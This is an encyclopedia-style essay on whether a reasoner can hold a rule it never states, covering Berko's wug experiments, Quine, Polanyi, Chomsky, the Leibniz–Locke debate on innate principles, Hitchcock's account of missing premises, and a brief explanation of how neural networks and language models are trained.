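# Tacit and explicit knowledge of rules: whether a reasoner can hold a principle it never states

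## Conforming to a rule, being guided by it and being able to state it

Tacit knowledge of a rule is knowledge that shapes what a person does, whether or not they can put it into words. The modern debate about it began in the 1960s, largely over language. The English plural is a convenient example. A fluent speaker says "cats" with an s sound, "dogs" with a z sound and "horses" with an extra syllable, and hardly ever slips. The rule is that the extra syllable comes after the hissing and buzzing sounds that end words like "bus", "buzz", "bush", "church" and "judge", the s sound comes after p, t, k, f and the th of "myth", and the z sound comes after everything else. If asked for the rule, the speaker may well answer "you add an s", which describes the spelling but gets the sound of "dogs" wrong.

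Memory could explain some of this, since everyone has heard the word "dogs" thousands of times. The psychologist Jean Berko avoided this problem in *The Child's Learning of English Morphology* (1958) by inventing words. She showed a picture of a birdlike creature, said it was a wug, then showed two of them and waited for the plural. All twelve adults said "wugs", and all of them said "gutches" for more than one gutch. Of the children, aged four to seven, 91% said "wugs".

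The same proportion of children could give the plural of "glass". But when Berko offered them "tass", a made-up word that rhymes with it, only 36% said "tasses", and 62% said with some conviction "one tass, two tass". So the children who said "glasses" conformed to the adult rule, but most of them cannot have been guided by it. They knew the word "glasses", and their own rule for new words left out the extra syllable.

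To conform to a rule, in this sense, is to behave as the rule requires, whatever the cause of the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives the example of the rule "add 2" and the series 2, 4, 6, 8, 10. Continuing with 12, 14, 16 accords with the rule, and continuing with 13, 19, 20 does not. Checking this requires only the rule and the numbers. A person who copies down the house numbers along one side of a street may conform to "add 2" without adding anything. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* describes a cyclist rounding a corner, whose movements fit a complicated set of equations that she need never have seen.

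To be guided by a rule is to behave as it requires because one has the rule. Philosophers disagree about what "having" a rule means. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates one common reading with a chess player: the rule that bishops move diagonally is among the causes of her moves because she knows it. The same article quotes the philosopher Jay Rosenberg, who uses a pigeon as an example of conforming to a rule without being guided by it. Training can get the bird to peck a key in the right circumstances, but it does not peck because a rule calls for pecking.

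Someone who can also state a rule is usually said to have explicit knowledge of it. Michael Dummett, a British philosopher of language, defined explicit knowledge as knowledge that a person can state when suitably questioned or prompted. A woman who knows that Chicago is the largest city in Illinois (an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy) knows this explicitly even if nobody ever asks her, because she would say so if asked. Most of her knowledge of how English works is not explicit, because she can use it without being able to state it.

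The best-known version of the contrast between conforming to a rule and being guided by it comes from the American philosopher W. V. Quine, who called the two "fitting" and "guiding" in *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory* (1970). He imagined two grammars of English, one modelled on Latin and one modern and streamlined, that allow exactly the same sentences. Boys at one Danish school learn English from the first grammar, boys at another learn it from the second, and all end up sounding alike. Both grammars therefore fit the speech of all the boys, but each guides only the boys who learned from it. For Quine, a rule fits any behaviour it truly describes, as the law of falling bodies fits a falling stone, but it guides only behaviour that it helps to cause.

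Quine then added that a rule guides only those who know it and can state it. It follows that the only rules of grammar guiding native speakers of English are a few remembered from school, and that the adults who said "wugs" were merely fitting the plural rule unless they could also state it when asked. Linguists who followed Noam Chomsky wanted something in between, rules that speakers heed without being able to state them. Quine asked what evidence could show that speakers had one such set of rules rather than another that produced the same results.

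Berko had already found a smaller case like that of the schoolboys, in which two rules fit the same behaviour. For words that do not already end in a hiss or a buzz, the children's plurals fit the short rule "add z", as long as the general sound pattern of English turns that z into an s after a k or a t. A longer rule that assigns the s and the z separately fits them equally well. Berko leaned towards the short rule, and remarked that it would be interesting to find a way to ask a child, "how do you make the plural?"

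### Polanyi's skills and Chomsky's grammar

*Knowledge, tacit*, an encyclopedia entry by C. F. Delaney (1998), traces the term "tacit knowledge" to Michael Polanyi, a chemist who became a philosopher of science, and follows it into linguistics and psychology. The term's meaning changed slightly as it moved between fields.

Polanyi (1966) observed in *The Logic of Tacit Inference* that a person may have no idea how she keeps her balance on a bicycle, or a completely mistaken idea, and still "go on cycling or swimming merrily". People can pick out a familiar face among a million but usually cannot say how. Medical students struggle for weeks before they can see the true shapes in an X-ray of a lung. Their teachers can show them specimens and correct them, but each student has to discover for himself something the teacher could not tell him, and afterwards he cannot tell it to anyone else either.

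Polanyi's explanation was that when we perceive a thing or perform a skilled action, we attend *from* many clues *to* the whole that they make up. The clues include sensations in the eye muscles and objects at the edge of vision, and we are aware of them only through what they contribute to the whole. Attending to them directly can wreck the performance, as when a pianist starts to think about his fingers. Polanyi also cited an experiment by the psychologists Richard Lazarus and Robert McCleary, who flashed nonsense syllables at people and followed certain syllables with an electric shock. The subjects soon showed signs of expecting the shock when those syllables appeared, but they could not identify the syllables when questioned.

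Polanyi had an example that runs the other way too, of a rule that a person can state and cannot use. A cyclist who starts to tip over by an angle $\alpha$ while travelling at speed $v$ can stay up by steering towards the side on which she is falling, along a curve of radius

$$r \propto \frac{v^2}{\alpha}.$$

Anyone can memorize the formula for balancing a bicycle in a minute and still fall off. The learner's knowledge of the formula is explicit in Dummett's sense, but it does not guide the learner's riding, and the riding does not even conform to it. Polanyi held that explicit knowledge always depends on a tacit grasp of how to apply it, so all knowledge is either tacit or rests on tacit knowledge.

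In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax*, Chomsky (1965) defined a generative grammar as a system of rules that assigns structures to sentences in an explicit and well-defined way. He held that every speaker of a language has "mastered and internalized" such a grammar. Speakers need not be aware of its rules and may be unable to become aware of them, and what they say about their own knowledge of the language may be wrong. The linguist's job, on this view, is to specify what the speaker knows, which may differ greatly from what the speaker reports.

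Polanyi and Chomsky both wrote about knowledge that its owner cannot put into words. Polanyi's cyclist has a knack that she acquired by practice and can teach better by showing than by telling, and Polanyi doubted that any written statement could replace it. Chomsky's speaker, if Chomsky is right, has a definite set of rules, which a linguist could in principle write down in full. Whether a reasoner can hold a principle it never states is mainly a question about Chomsky's kind of knowledge, because it assumes that there is a principle to hold.

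### Four senses of "never states"

"She never stated the principle" can mean several things that are easily confused. The weakest is that she did not say it aloud. Someone who argues "this is a heron, so it has feathers" has not mentioned that herons have feathers, but would do so at once if anyone looked puzzled.

She may also not have thought of the principle at the time. Chess players do not recite the rule for bishops before each move. Polanyi describes a learner who memorises a driving manual and then practises until the text sinks to the back of his mind and becomes part of the skill. The driver could still recite some of it if asked.

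A reasoner may never have formulated the rule she follows, even to herself. Thomas Nagel, in an argument described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, compared this case with psychoanalysis. A patient denies having some attitude, then recognises it as his own when the analyst describes it clearly enough and in the right circumstances. He must recognise it "from the inside", rather than merely infer it from his own behaviour. Nagel thought that speakers often recognise a well-formulated rule of grammar in the same way, after obeying it for years. Where such recognition is possible in principle, he held, there is good reason to speak of knowledge, even if nobody ever formulates the rule. The philosopher Stephen Stich doubted that ordinary speakers would recognise the more abstract and technical rules of linguistics in this way.

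In the most demanding sense of "never states", the reasoner cannot formulate the principle at all. Chomsky claimed this about most of the rules in any interesting grammar, which he placed beyond even potential consciousness. For simpler rules the inability may be temporary. A speaker who has no concept of a voiced consonant cannot state the plural rule properly, but could after a few lessons in phonetics. A linguist may also be able to state a rule that the speaker cannot.

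Dummett's definition settles most of these cases. Knowledge of a principle that someone leaves unsaid, or does not have in mind at the moment, is still explicit if they would state the principle when asked, but not if they cannot formulate it. Nagel's cases are harder to classify because the answer depends on how much help "suitable" prompting may include. A speaker who works out the rule after a few well-chosen questions has stated it, but it is much less clear that a speaker has done so if she only nods when a linguist shows her the finished rule.

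A premise is a statement from which a reasoner draws a conclusion. In the heron argument, the premises "herons have feathers" and "this is a heron" together yield "this has feathers". A rule of inference permits the step from premises to conclusion, and it need not be stated in the argument. The rule here permits the step from any two statements of the forms "As have F" and "this is an A" to "this has F".

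### Neural networks

A computer program that continues "one wug, two" with "wugs" also conforms to the plural rule. If the program is a neural network, no programmer wrote the rule into it, so it is unclear whether the network contains the rule in any sense.

A neural network is, at bottom, a very large piece of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers that represents the input, passes it through a series of layers and puts out another list of numbers. In the simplest design, each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers that reach it by multipliers of its own, adds up the results and applies a simple fixed function $f$ to the total:

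$$a = f(w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n + b).$$

The multipliers $w_1, \dots, w_n$ are the network's *weights* (people usually count the constant $b$ as one too), and the result $a$ is the unit's *activation*. In ordinary use the weights stay the same across inputs, while the activations are computed again for each input. So any lasting knowledge of English a network has must be in its weights, and its processing of a particular sentence consists of activations.

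The weights start out as random numbers, and *training* adjusts them. For each batch of examples, a training program measures how far the network's output is from the desired one. This measure is the loss, $L$. The program works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower the loss, and then moves the weight a little in the direction that lowers it:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \, \frac{\partial L}{\partial w},$$

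where $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the step. It does this over and over, through an enormous number of examples. A *language model* is a network whose training consists, to begin with, in predicting the next word or piece of a word in a vast collection of text. It writes by producing one piece, adding that piece to the text so far and going round again. *Fine-tuning* is further training of a network that already works, on a smaller set of examples that someone has chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions or marking essays to a particular standard. The engineers choose the design, the examples and the measure of loss. They do not choose the individual weights, of which a large model has billions, and the weights do not come with labels.

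Many language models now write a passage of reasoning, called the *chain of thought*, before they answer. Each word becomes part of the input for the next, so the passage can change the answer. But it need not describe the activations that produce each word. A rule missing from the chain of thought may be missing from the network too, or it may be present but unwritten, much as a speaker can leave a premise out of an argument.

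Researchers can change a chosen internal value in a network and run the same input again, which they can seldom do with a person. In such an *intervention*, they may set a group of activations to zero, replace them with activations from a different input, or alter some of the weights, and then see how the output differs. Suppose a model writes "two wugs", but writes "two wug" when certain activations are set to zero. If the same change also spoils the plurals of "gutch" and "lun" but leaves past tenses unchanged, those activations contribute to plurals in general. If it spoils only "wugs", the experimenter has learned only about that word.

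## Leibniz on principles used without being thought of

At the end of the seventeenth century, John Locke and G. W. Leibniz disagreed about whether people can have principles in their minds that they have never thought of. Neither could alter one part of a reasoner and see what changed, so they could only watch how people reason and ask them what they know.

Locke, an English philosopher, began *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690) by attacking innate principles, meaning truths that are in the mind from the start. He chose the two most respected examples, "Whatever is, is" and "It is impossible for the same thing to be and not to be". Philosophers call the second the principle of contradiction. Defenders of innate principles argued that everyone agrees to these maxims, and inferred that everyone is born with them. Locke replied that people might agree for some other reason, and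 that they do not all agree, since children have no notion of the maxims and a great part of mankind has never heard of them.

Locke thought it "near a contradiction" to say that a soul contains truths it does not perceive. If saying that a maxim is in a child's mind unnoticed means only that the child is able to learn it, then every truth that anyone ever learns is innate. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett uses an example in *Leibniz's New Essays* to show how weak such a claim would be. Anyone who now knows that the San Andreas fault lies where two tectonic plates meet must always have had the capacity to know it.

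Locke's remaining objection was that people learn particular truths before general ones. They accept at once that green is not red, many of them without ever having heard that the same thing cannot be and not be. If the particular truth comes first and seems evident on its own, there is little reason to suppose that it depends on the general one.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness* also describes Locke's practical worry that people who cannot find innate principles in themselves have to take them from people who say they can. Leibniz had some sympathy with this worry. He wanted proofs even of axioms, and thought Locke was right to attack people who use the word "innate" to protect their prejudices.

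### The suppressed premise

Leibniz, a German philosopher and mathematician, wrote his reply to Locke, *New Essays on Human Understanding*, as a dialogue in French, in which Philalethes speaks for Locke and Theophilus for Leibniz. He finished it in about 1704, the year Locke died, but it was not published until 1765. Bennett put it into plain modern English in 2005. Theophilus immediately gives up universal agreement as a proof. He remarks that nearly every nation took up smoking tobacco in less than a century, so a belief could spread by word of mouth too.

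Theophilus claims that everyone constantly *uses* the principle of contradiction without attending to it. His evidence is that anyone will be upset when a liar contradicts himself about something that matters to them. He compares this with an enthymeme, an argument with an unstated premise. He says the missing premise is "potentially" in mind, though we neither state it nor think of it.

The comparison with enthymemes is a good answer to the claim that people must be thinking of a principle whenever they use it, but a less good answer about Locke's children. The person who argued that a heron must have feathers knew her missing premise explicitly, whereas a child, like many adults, cannot state the principle of contradiction when asked. Ordinary enthymemes are therefore evidence that people can rely, without thinking of it, on a premise they have formulated before or easily could. Leibniz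 needed this to be true also of principles that a person has never formulated.

### Memory and marble

His next reply appeals to memory. We know countless things that we are not thinking about, and some of them fail to come to mind even when we need them. The French preface to *Nouveaux Essais sur l'Entendement* gives the example of a song, where we need only the beginning to remember the rest. Philalethes admits that he spoke too broadly when he said that we perceive every truth in our minds.

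The admission does little to weaken Philalethes's position, because the singer once learned the song. He now says that a person must have learned, and at some time explicitly known, everything they know. A truth that someone has never yet known can be "in the mind" only in the sense that the mind is able to learn it. Locke's opponent must therefore say either that the child has already been aware of the maxim, which seems false, or that the maxim is merely learnable, like the facts about the San Andreas fault.

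Memory can hold learned knowledge that we are not thinking of, and Leibniz first asks why nature could not have given us unlearned knowledge in the same way. This shows only that such knowledge is possible. His better argument, a little later, is that if truths in the mind are thoughts, we lose each one as soon as we think of something else, which nobody believes. If they are dispositions, we may have some that we have never thought about. Locke could still argue that all such dispositions come from experience, but he would need a reason beyond the fact that they count as knowledge.

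Followers of Plato had met Locke's demand for earlier awareness by supposing that the soul learned its innate truths in a previous life. Leibniz found no basis for this. The soul would have needed some innate knowledge in that earlier life too, so the same question would arise about that life.

Leibniz still had to explain how a truth could be in the mind of someone who had never been aware of it, without meaning simply that the person could learn it. He held that the mind has more than a bare capacity for the truths of logic and mathematics, such as wax has for shapes or a blank page has for words. In Bennett and Peter Remnant's 1981 translation, it has "a disposition, an aptitude, a preformation" from which such truths can be derived. He compared the mind to a block of marble whose veins mark out the figure of Hercules. A uniform block could as readily become a statue of anyone else, but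 the veined block is already inclined towards Hercules, though a sculptor still has to work hard to bring the figure out.

Bennett doubts that Leibniz had a clear idea of such a disposition, and complains that there is "nothing in the least dispositional about a vein". A vein is a feature of the stone, but that may be what makes the comparison useful. The block tends to come out as Hercules because of a structure that was there before the sculptor arrived, and some lasting structure in the mind might similarly explain why people accept certain truths so readily. Leibniz does not describe this structure. He comes closest in the preface, in a remark quoted by the historian of philosophy Markku Roinila in *Common Notions and Instincts as Sources of Moral Knowledge*, that certain "actualities, often insensible ones" always accompany these potentialities.

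Bennett suggests a reply that he thinks Leibniz could have made. To have the capacity to become aware of knowing some truth $P$ is for a conditional of this form to be true:

$$\text{if } Q \text{ happens, then I shall be aware of knowing } P.$$

Capacities differ in what $Q$ has to be. For the San Andreas fault, $Q$ has to include some experience, such as looking at a map or reading a book on geology. For a truth of arithmetic, it may be enough to think in the right way, or just to grow up. When someone arrives at a truth without outside help, it is reasonable to say that she knew it all along and has only now become aware of it. That would give Leibniz a sense of "in the mind" that does not apply to everything a person can learn.

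Bennett goes on to point out that this cannot be Leibniz's whole answer, because Leibniz thinks we sometimes need the senses to become aware of innate knowledge. A pupil may need a teacher's words, which on Leibniz's view make the pupil aware of knowledge that was already there. In such cases Leibniz gives no independent account of what was there before the lesson.

The suggestion also covers far too much for anyone interested in the principles people *use*. Leibniz says that the whole of arithmetic and geometry is within us. He mentions Plato's story of Socrates leading a child to difficult truths by asking questions, and a Swedish boy who did complex sums in his head before he could read or write. But most of the theorems a person could work out with her eyes closed play no part in anything she does. The distinction between a disposition and a bare capacity helps with Locke's question about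 what is in the mind, but it does not identify which of those things a person uses in reasoning.

### Muscles and tendons

Philalethes then repeats that particular truths are more familiar than general ones. Theophilus agrees that we become aware of particular truths first, but says that in what he calls the order of nature, the reasons for them lie in general truths. We can learn that green is not red years before we hear of the principle of contradiction, and that principle can still be the reason green is not red.

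Leibniz goes on to call general principles the core and mortar of our thoughts. Even if we never think of them, "they are necessary for thought, as muscles and tendons are for walking", in the 1981 translation that Bennett quotes. Leibniz adds that picking out the principles one by one takes more attention to our own thinking than most people give it. He compares people who use principles without picking them out to the Chinese, who had the basis for an alphabet because they used articulate sounds as Europeans do, but had not thought of making one.

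Tendons are a much better comparison than veins for a principle in use. A walker uses her tendons in every step, whether or not she knows about them, and an injury to one affects every step. If a principle of logic is in a reasoner in the same way, it helps produce her inferences. It then guides her in Quine's sense of the word, though she does not meet his requirement that she be able to state it.

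Leibniz also says that we walk in conformity with the laws of mechanics without thinking about them, but he is wrong to treat this as the same sort of case. Those laws are equally true of a falling stone, Quine's example of behaviour that merely fits a rule. They are not in a walker's legs the way her tendons are.

The comparison with tendons also has a drawback, because a tendon is neither true nor false and nobody could cite one as a reason for a conclusion. Leibniz wants principles both to help produce an inference, as tendons help produce a step, and to justify it, as a suppressed premise can.

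### Trying to defend an inference

He brings the two together in an argument in section 19 of the chapter, where Philalethes has just objected that people accept "green is not red" without knowing any general maxim. In Bennett's modern wording, Theophilus answers that "the force of the inference lies partly in what is being suppressed". In an invented case based on his earlier mention of lying, a dealer says at noon that he sold his last horse that morning, and an hour later he says that he did not. A customer concludes that one of the two statements is false.

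1. The customer's inference has force: what the dealer said supports the conclusion.
2. The dealer's two statements do not supply all of this force by themselves.
3. The rest must come from something that the customer has left out.
4. It can come only from the principle that the same thing cannot both be and not be, as the customer will discover if he tries to defend the inference.
5. So the customer relies on the principle, although he is not thinking of it.

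"Force" might mean that the inference is a good one. Then steps 1 to 4 are plausible, at least if the principle has to be an extra premise. (It may instead be a rule by which the customer reasons, since treating every such rule as a premise threatens a regress.) But the steps are about the inference, and would be just as true if a parrot had uttered it. They imply that the conclusion would be unsupported if the principle were false, but not that the customer has the principle.

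Leibniz gives an example of this a few sections later. "Common arithmeticians", he says, learn their rules from other people and do not know the principles behind them. At best they try the rules out on some examples. Suppose one of them does a long division correctly. The method is sound because of certain theorems, which anyone defending it properly would have to prove. The arithmetician relies on those theorems as someone crossing a bridge relies on the strength of the steel, without needing any view about them. Leibniz would say that the theorems are in the arithmetician potentially, but that only means that he could work them out.

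"Force" could also mean whatever moves the customer to draw the conclusion. Then it has to be something in the customer, as Leibniz wants, but step 4 becomes doubtful because several other things in him could have the same effect. He may have learned from experience to distrust dealers who change their story, or he may have a narrow rule about sales. Leibniz thinks that animals rely entirely on habits of this kind. They expect a new situation to turn out like similar earlier ones, and some people, whom he calls "simple empirics", often do the same.

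In section 21, Philalethes suggests another candidate: the mind cannot judge otherwise because of the nature of things. On this view, the customer simply sees that the horse cannot have been both sold and not sold. Theophilus replies that the nature of things and the nature of the mind work together, and that considering the nature of things is often just a way of knowing the nature of the mind. This explains how the suggestion might fit into his system, but it gives Locke no reason to accept the system.

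The argument therefore works only if what justifies the customer's inference is also what led him to make it. Asking him to defend the inference might provide some evidence. Suppose he says, "Well, a horse can't be both sold and not sold." He may have had the principle all along and now put it into words, or he may have thought of it only when someone asked. His answer is also narrower than the principle of contradiction, and it justifies his inference just as well. The same problem arose with Berko's plurals, where a short rule and a long one both fitted what the children said.

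The customer might also fail completely and simply repeat that the dealer is lying. This would not trouble Leibniz, because he expects most people to be bad at sorting out their principles. The test is therefore rather weak, since a good defence somewhat supports Leibniz but a bad one hardly counts against him. It would be stronger if it included predictions about other cases. If the customer reasons from the general principle, he should object to contradictions about ships and birthdays as well as horses.

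Leibniz gives the beginnings of such a test in his preface, when he discusses animals. He says that animals and simple empirics, who rely on past experience alone, go wrong when a new case resembles the old ones but the underlying reasons have changed, which is why people can trap animals so easily. Someone who has grasped the reason behind a regularity can tell when to expect an exception. Two reasoners who agree about every familiar case may therefore judge an unfamiliar one differently, even if neither states anything.

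### Natural logic and moral instinct

In the next chapter Leibniz extends the idea from single maxims to the rules of inference. He says that everyone uses these rules by a "natural logic" without being aware of them. We have a confused knowledge of them that works like an instinct, and logicians can later demonstrate the reasons for what we do.

The encyclopedia article *Innate Ideas, Nativism* separates practical knowledge of logic from declarative knowledge of it. All normal people can reason in accordance with logical laws, but few can state the laws or would even recognise them if someone else stated them. If Leibniz means only this practical ability by "confused knowledge", Locke can agree with him, since Locke never denied that people are born able to reason. Leibniz disagrees with Locke only if he means that a person's mind somehow contains the laws, and her ability to reason well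 does not establish that.

Leibniz says something similar about morality, though the case is weaker. He thinks we can find innate truths in ourselves either by demonstrating them through reason, which he calls the natural light, or by being led to them by an instinct. We know by instinct, for example, that we should pursue joy and avoid sorrow. Instinct also gives us affection for other people, a sense of dignity and the pangs of a bad conscience. Leibniz says God gave us these instincts because morality is more important than arithmetic and we cannot always wait for a proof. Roinila likewise argues that, for Leibniz, a moral instinct can anticipate reasoning whose conclusions are not yet available.

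Philalethes objects that a desire for happiness is an inclination and not a truth. Theophilus answers that an inclination becomes a precept when the understanding expresses it, and that if the inclination is innate, so is the precept. But the objection seems right about people who have never expressed the inclination they have. A baby who likes milk does not hold the principle that one should drink milk. Leibniz himself says that instinct leads us to act humanely because we enjoy it, and reason because it is right. A person moved only by the pleasure does what the moral rule requires, but it is hard to see what part the rule plays in her action.

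Leibniz's discussion of the Golden Rule makes the difficulty worse. The rule tells us to treat other people the way we want them to treat us. Leibniz observes that we would all like more than our share, but it does not follow that we ought to give others more than theirs. He concludes that the rule really means that we judge more fairly when we adopt other people's point of view. Someone may have found the rule compelling all her life without settling on either reading, and it is then unclear which principle she held.

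It is also hard to say what behaviour would count against a moral instinct. Philalethes points out that some ancient peoples left unwanted infants to die, which would be surprising if nature had taught them to care for their children. Leibniz replies that passions can overcome these instincts and customs can distort them. That is true of many real dispositions, since a person who is afraid of heights may still climb a ladder. But unless we can say when an instinct should prevail, how parents treat their children gives us little evidence of what is innate in them.

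### Using a principle and being born with it

Leibniz claims both that people use principles they are not thinking of and that they are born with those principles. The first claim can be true without the second. Berko's adults, for example, said "gutches" without having to think about hissing sounds, but nobody is born with the rules for English plurals. Leibniz allows for this when he says that the tendencies in our minds may be "natural or acquired". Locke could have accepted everything Leibniz says about enthymemes and tendons, and added that experience had put the principles in the mind.

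Leibniz defends the second claim with a separate argument, which starts from the difference between what always happens and what must happen. The senses show us only instances, and no number of instances can prove that something is necessary. The Greeks and Romans, for example, found that day and night always followed each other within twenty-four hours, but they would have been wrong to think that this was so everywhere, because it fails near the North Pole. Yet we know that some truths of arithmetic are necessary, so Leibniz concludes that the basis of that knowledge must come from within the mind.

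Bennett finds half of Leibniz's argument plausible, namely that experience may entitle us to think something has always been so but cannot teach us that it must be so. He is much less persuaded that we know a truth to be necessary because we find it written in our souls, and asks whether a lie could not be written there too. If he is right, Leibniz has not explained how we know necessary truths, innate or otherwise. This objection does not affect the example of the customer and the horse dealer. Whether the customer reasons from the principle of contradiction depends on what is in his mind when he draws his conclusion, not on whether he got the principle from God, his parents or years of buying horses.

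## Finding the premise an argument leaves out

In his comparison with enthymemes, Leibniz assumes that a particular premise is missing and that someone could identify it. In the best-known example, from Aristotle's *Rhetoric*, the missing premise is easy to identify. To show that an athlete called Doreius has won a contest with a crown as its prize, a speaker need only say that Doreius has won at the Olympics. Everyone in the audience knows that Olympic victors get a crown and will supply that premise themselves.

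A syllogism is an argument whose conclusion follows necessarily from its premises, and logic textbooks usually define an enthymeme as an incomplete syllogism. The philosopher David Hitchcock, in *The Problem of Missing Premisses*, traces this definition to the Stoics. Aristotle defined an enthymeme as a syllogism from likelihoods or signs, such as "he has a fever, so he is ill". He said only that it *often* has fewer premises than a full syllogism, and according to Antoine Braet, in *The Enthymeme in Aristotle's Rhetoric*, scholars still disagree about how much to read into this. Aristotle's advice to be brief need not mean leaving out anything that logic requires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Brevity of the Enthymeme* illustrates this with the argument that the Scythians have no flute-players because they have no vines. A speaker could mention the parties and drunken guests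 that connect wine with flutes, but would do better to start from a premise closer to the conclusion.

The speaker who mentions Doreius and the people listening all know the missing premise explicitly. But people reading an old book or hearing a stranger on the radio can't ask the arguer which premise was left out. In Hitchcock's samples of arguments from scholarly books and calls to radio talk shows, the conclusion followed logically from the stated premises in only 6% of the scholarly arguments and 7.7% of the spoken ones. The others don't all have a missing premise, because some arguments are meant only to show that their conclusion is probable. But if most of them do, people leave out premises very often when they argue.

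### From one argument to a general principle

An easy way to complete any argument is to join its premises and conclusion in an "if-then" statement and add that statement as a premise. Logicians call this statement the argument's associated conditional. For the argument about Doreius, it is "If Doreius has won at the Olympics, then Doreius has won a crowned contest."

The trouble is that this works for every argument, however bad. Hitchcock's *Enthymematic Arguments* (1985) gives the example "Two plus two equals four, so Ulan Bator is the capital of Outer Mongolia", which becomes valid as soon as someone adds the matching conditional. The conditional also fails to explain how people criticise arguments. Suppose someone argues that the contraceptive Depo-Provera is safe because it is effective. A critic answers that another contraceptive, the Dalkon Shield, was effective too, and was not safe.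 This is a good reply, but it would be beside the point if the argument assumed only something about Depo-Provera. Hitchcock concludes that the assumption must be general, and he gives a procedure for finding it:

1. Write down the associated conditional.
2. Find the words or phrases with content, such as names of things, qualities and activities, that occur in it more than once. At least one of them must occur in both a premise and the conclusion.
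3. Replace each of them with a variable, using the same variable at every occurrence.
4. Take the result to hold for every value of the variables, and put it into ordinary English.

For Doreius, step 3 gives "If $x$ has won at the Olympics, then $x$ has won a crowned contest", and step 4 gives "Everyone who has won at the Olympics has won a crowned contest." Hitchcock calls such a statement a covering generalisation of the argument. For the incomplete syllogisms of traditional logic, the covering generalisation is always equivalent to the premise the textbooks would supply. The procedure also works for many other arguments.

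The generalisation about winners is weaker than the premise Aristotle had in mind, which was that the Olympics are a crowned contest. It would be true even if the Olympics awarded no crowns, as long as they admitted only athletes who had already won a crown elsewhere.

Hitchcock can get Aristotle's premise by rewording the argument so that a longer phrase repeats: "Some contest at the Olympics is a contest that Doreius has won, so some contest that Doreius has won is a crowned contest." Replacing the whole phrase "contest that Doreius has won" with a variable gives:

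> For every $F$, if some contest at the Olympics is an $F$, then some $F$ is a crowned contest.

Now let $F$ be "contest without a crown". If any Olympic contest had no crown, it would follow that some contest without a crown had a crown, which is impossible. So every Olympic contest has a crown, as Aristotle said. The same reasoning therefore yields two missing premises, depending on how the analyst words it.

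### Marijuana and alcohol

The choice matters more in an argument that people actually dispute. Hitchcock's example is that marijuana should be legal because it is no more dangerous than alcohol, which is legal already. Let $D(x,y)$ mean that $x$ is no more dangerous than $y$, $L(x)$ that $x$ is legal, and $S(x)$ that $x$ should be legal. With $m$ for marijuana and $a$ for alcohol, the associated conditional is

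$$D(m,a) \land L(a) \rightarrow S(m).$$

Three terms occur more than once: "marijuana", "alcohol" and "legal". An analyst may replace only the first with a variable, or the first two, or all three:

$$\forall x\,[D(x,a) \land L(a) \rightarrow S(x)]$$

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,[D(x,y) \land L(y) \rightarrow S(x)]$$

$$\forall x\,\forall y\,\forall P\,[D(x,y) \land y \text{ has } P \rightarrow x \text{ should have } P]$$

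The analyst also has to decide what $x$ and $y$ range over. The combinations give very different "hidden premises".

| Terms replaced | Range of $x$ and $y$ | Premise supplied | What a critic could say |
|---|---|---|---|
| marijuana | substances | If alcohol is legal, any substance no more dangerous than alcohol should be legal. | Only comparisons with alcohol count. |
| marijuana, alcohol | substances | Any substance no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal. | In the nineteenth century, when opium was legal, this would have favoured legal heroin. |
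| marijuana, alcohol | anything | Anything no more dangerous than something legal should be legal. | Driving without a seat belt is no more dangerous than hang-gliding. |
| marijuana, alcohol | recreational drugs | Any recreational drug no more dangerous than a legal one should be legal. | The objection about heroin still applies, but the one about seat belts does not. |
| all three | substances | Any substance no more dangerous than another should have all its properties. | Marijuana should have the chemical properties of alcohol. |

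Hitchcock chooses between the versions of the premise by asking which objections would be fair. He thinks a critic may bring up heroin and opium, so the premise cannot be about alcohol alone. An objection about seat belts seems unfair to him, because the argument compares two mood-altering drugs, and nobody who gave it would have meant anything about chemical properties. That leaves the version about recreational drugs.

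Hitchcock's general rule is to attribute to an argument the most general covering generalisation that is plausible in the context. The analyst replaces every repeated term with a variable, replaces repeated phrases whole, and lets each variable range over the whole category that its term belongs to. The analyst should generalise less only where one of these steps would give something implausible or the context narrows the subject. Hitchcock starts with a broad principle because arguments are implicitly general, and he narrows it out of charity, which means reading an unclear passage in the way that makes the best case for it.

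The rule is sensible for judging an argument but less useful for finding out what somebody thinks. A libertarian might offer the marijuana argument and mean the version that covers anything, including seat belts. Someone else may care only about the hypocrisy of a government that sells licences to bars. Both use the same words, so anyone applying the rule would attribute the same premise to both unless they said more.

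Context can also narrow a principle so far that it is hard to believe anyone had it in mind. Robert Ennis, a philosopher of education, was helping Michael Scriven find the way to Detroit airport when he said, "The sign says 'Chicago', so we should turn right there." In its general form, the argument assumes that one should follow any sign for Chicago, but following such a sign at the airport exit would have led them away from the airport. Hitchcock therefore adds what both men knew about where they were. The principle becomes that anyone on the I-96 who has crossed the Ambassador Bridge and wants the I-94 to Detroit airport should follow the signs for Chicago. This may well be true, but Ennis needed only a belief about one junction.

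Even trained readers often disagree about whether an argument leaves anything out. In *A Resource for Enthymeme Detection in Controversial Political Discourse*, Pastor and Oostdijk (2026) had at least three people read each of 1,482 tweets about immigration or covid and mark those with an unstated premise or conclusion. The readers' agreement was 0.516, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Pastor and Oostdijk think some of the disagreement came from the difficulty of the task and some from real differences in how people fill in an argument. They also cite an earlier project in which people wrote linking premises freely, and only 32% of the words overlapped. Some presumably expressed the same premise differently, but the figure gives little reason to expect a single right answer.

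### What the argument needs and what the arguer uses

Ennis distinguished the assumptions an argument *needs* in order to work from those the arguer *uses* in making it. Hitchcock calls them the argument's assumption and the arguer's assumption. They differ most clearly in bad arguments, such as his example "All socialists support trade unions, so you are a socialist."

Most people would guess that the arguer is also thinking "you support trade unions". Adding this premise does not make the argument valid, because people who are not socialists can support trade unions too. To be valid, the argument needs a covering generalisation such as "You have every property whose possessors all support trade unions." This is absurd, because it implies that you are a union president if all union presidents support trade unions. The arguer probably used the ordinary premise and reasoned badly from it.

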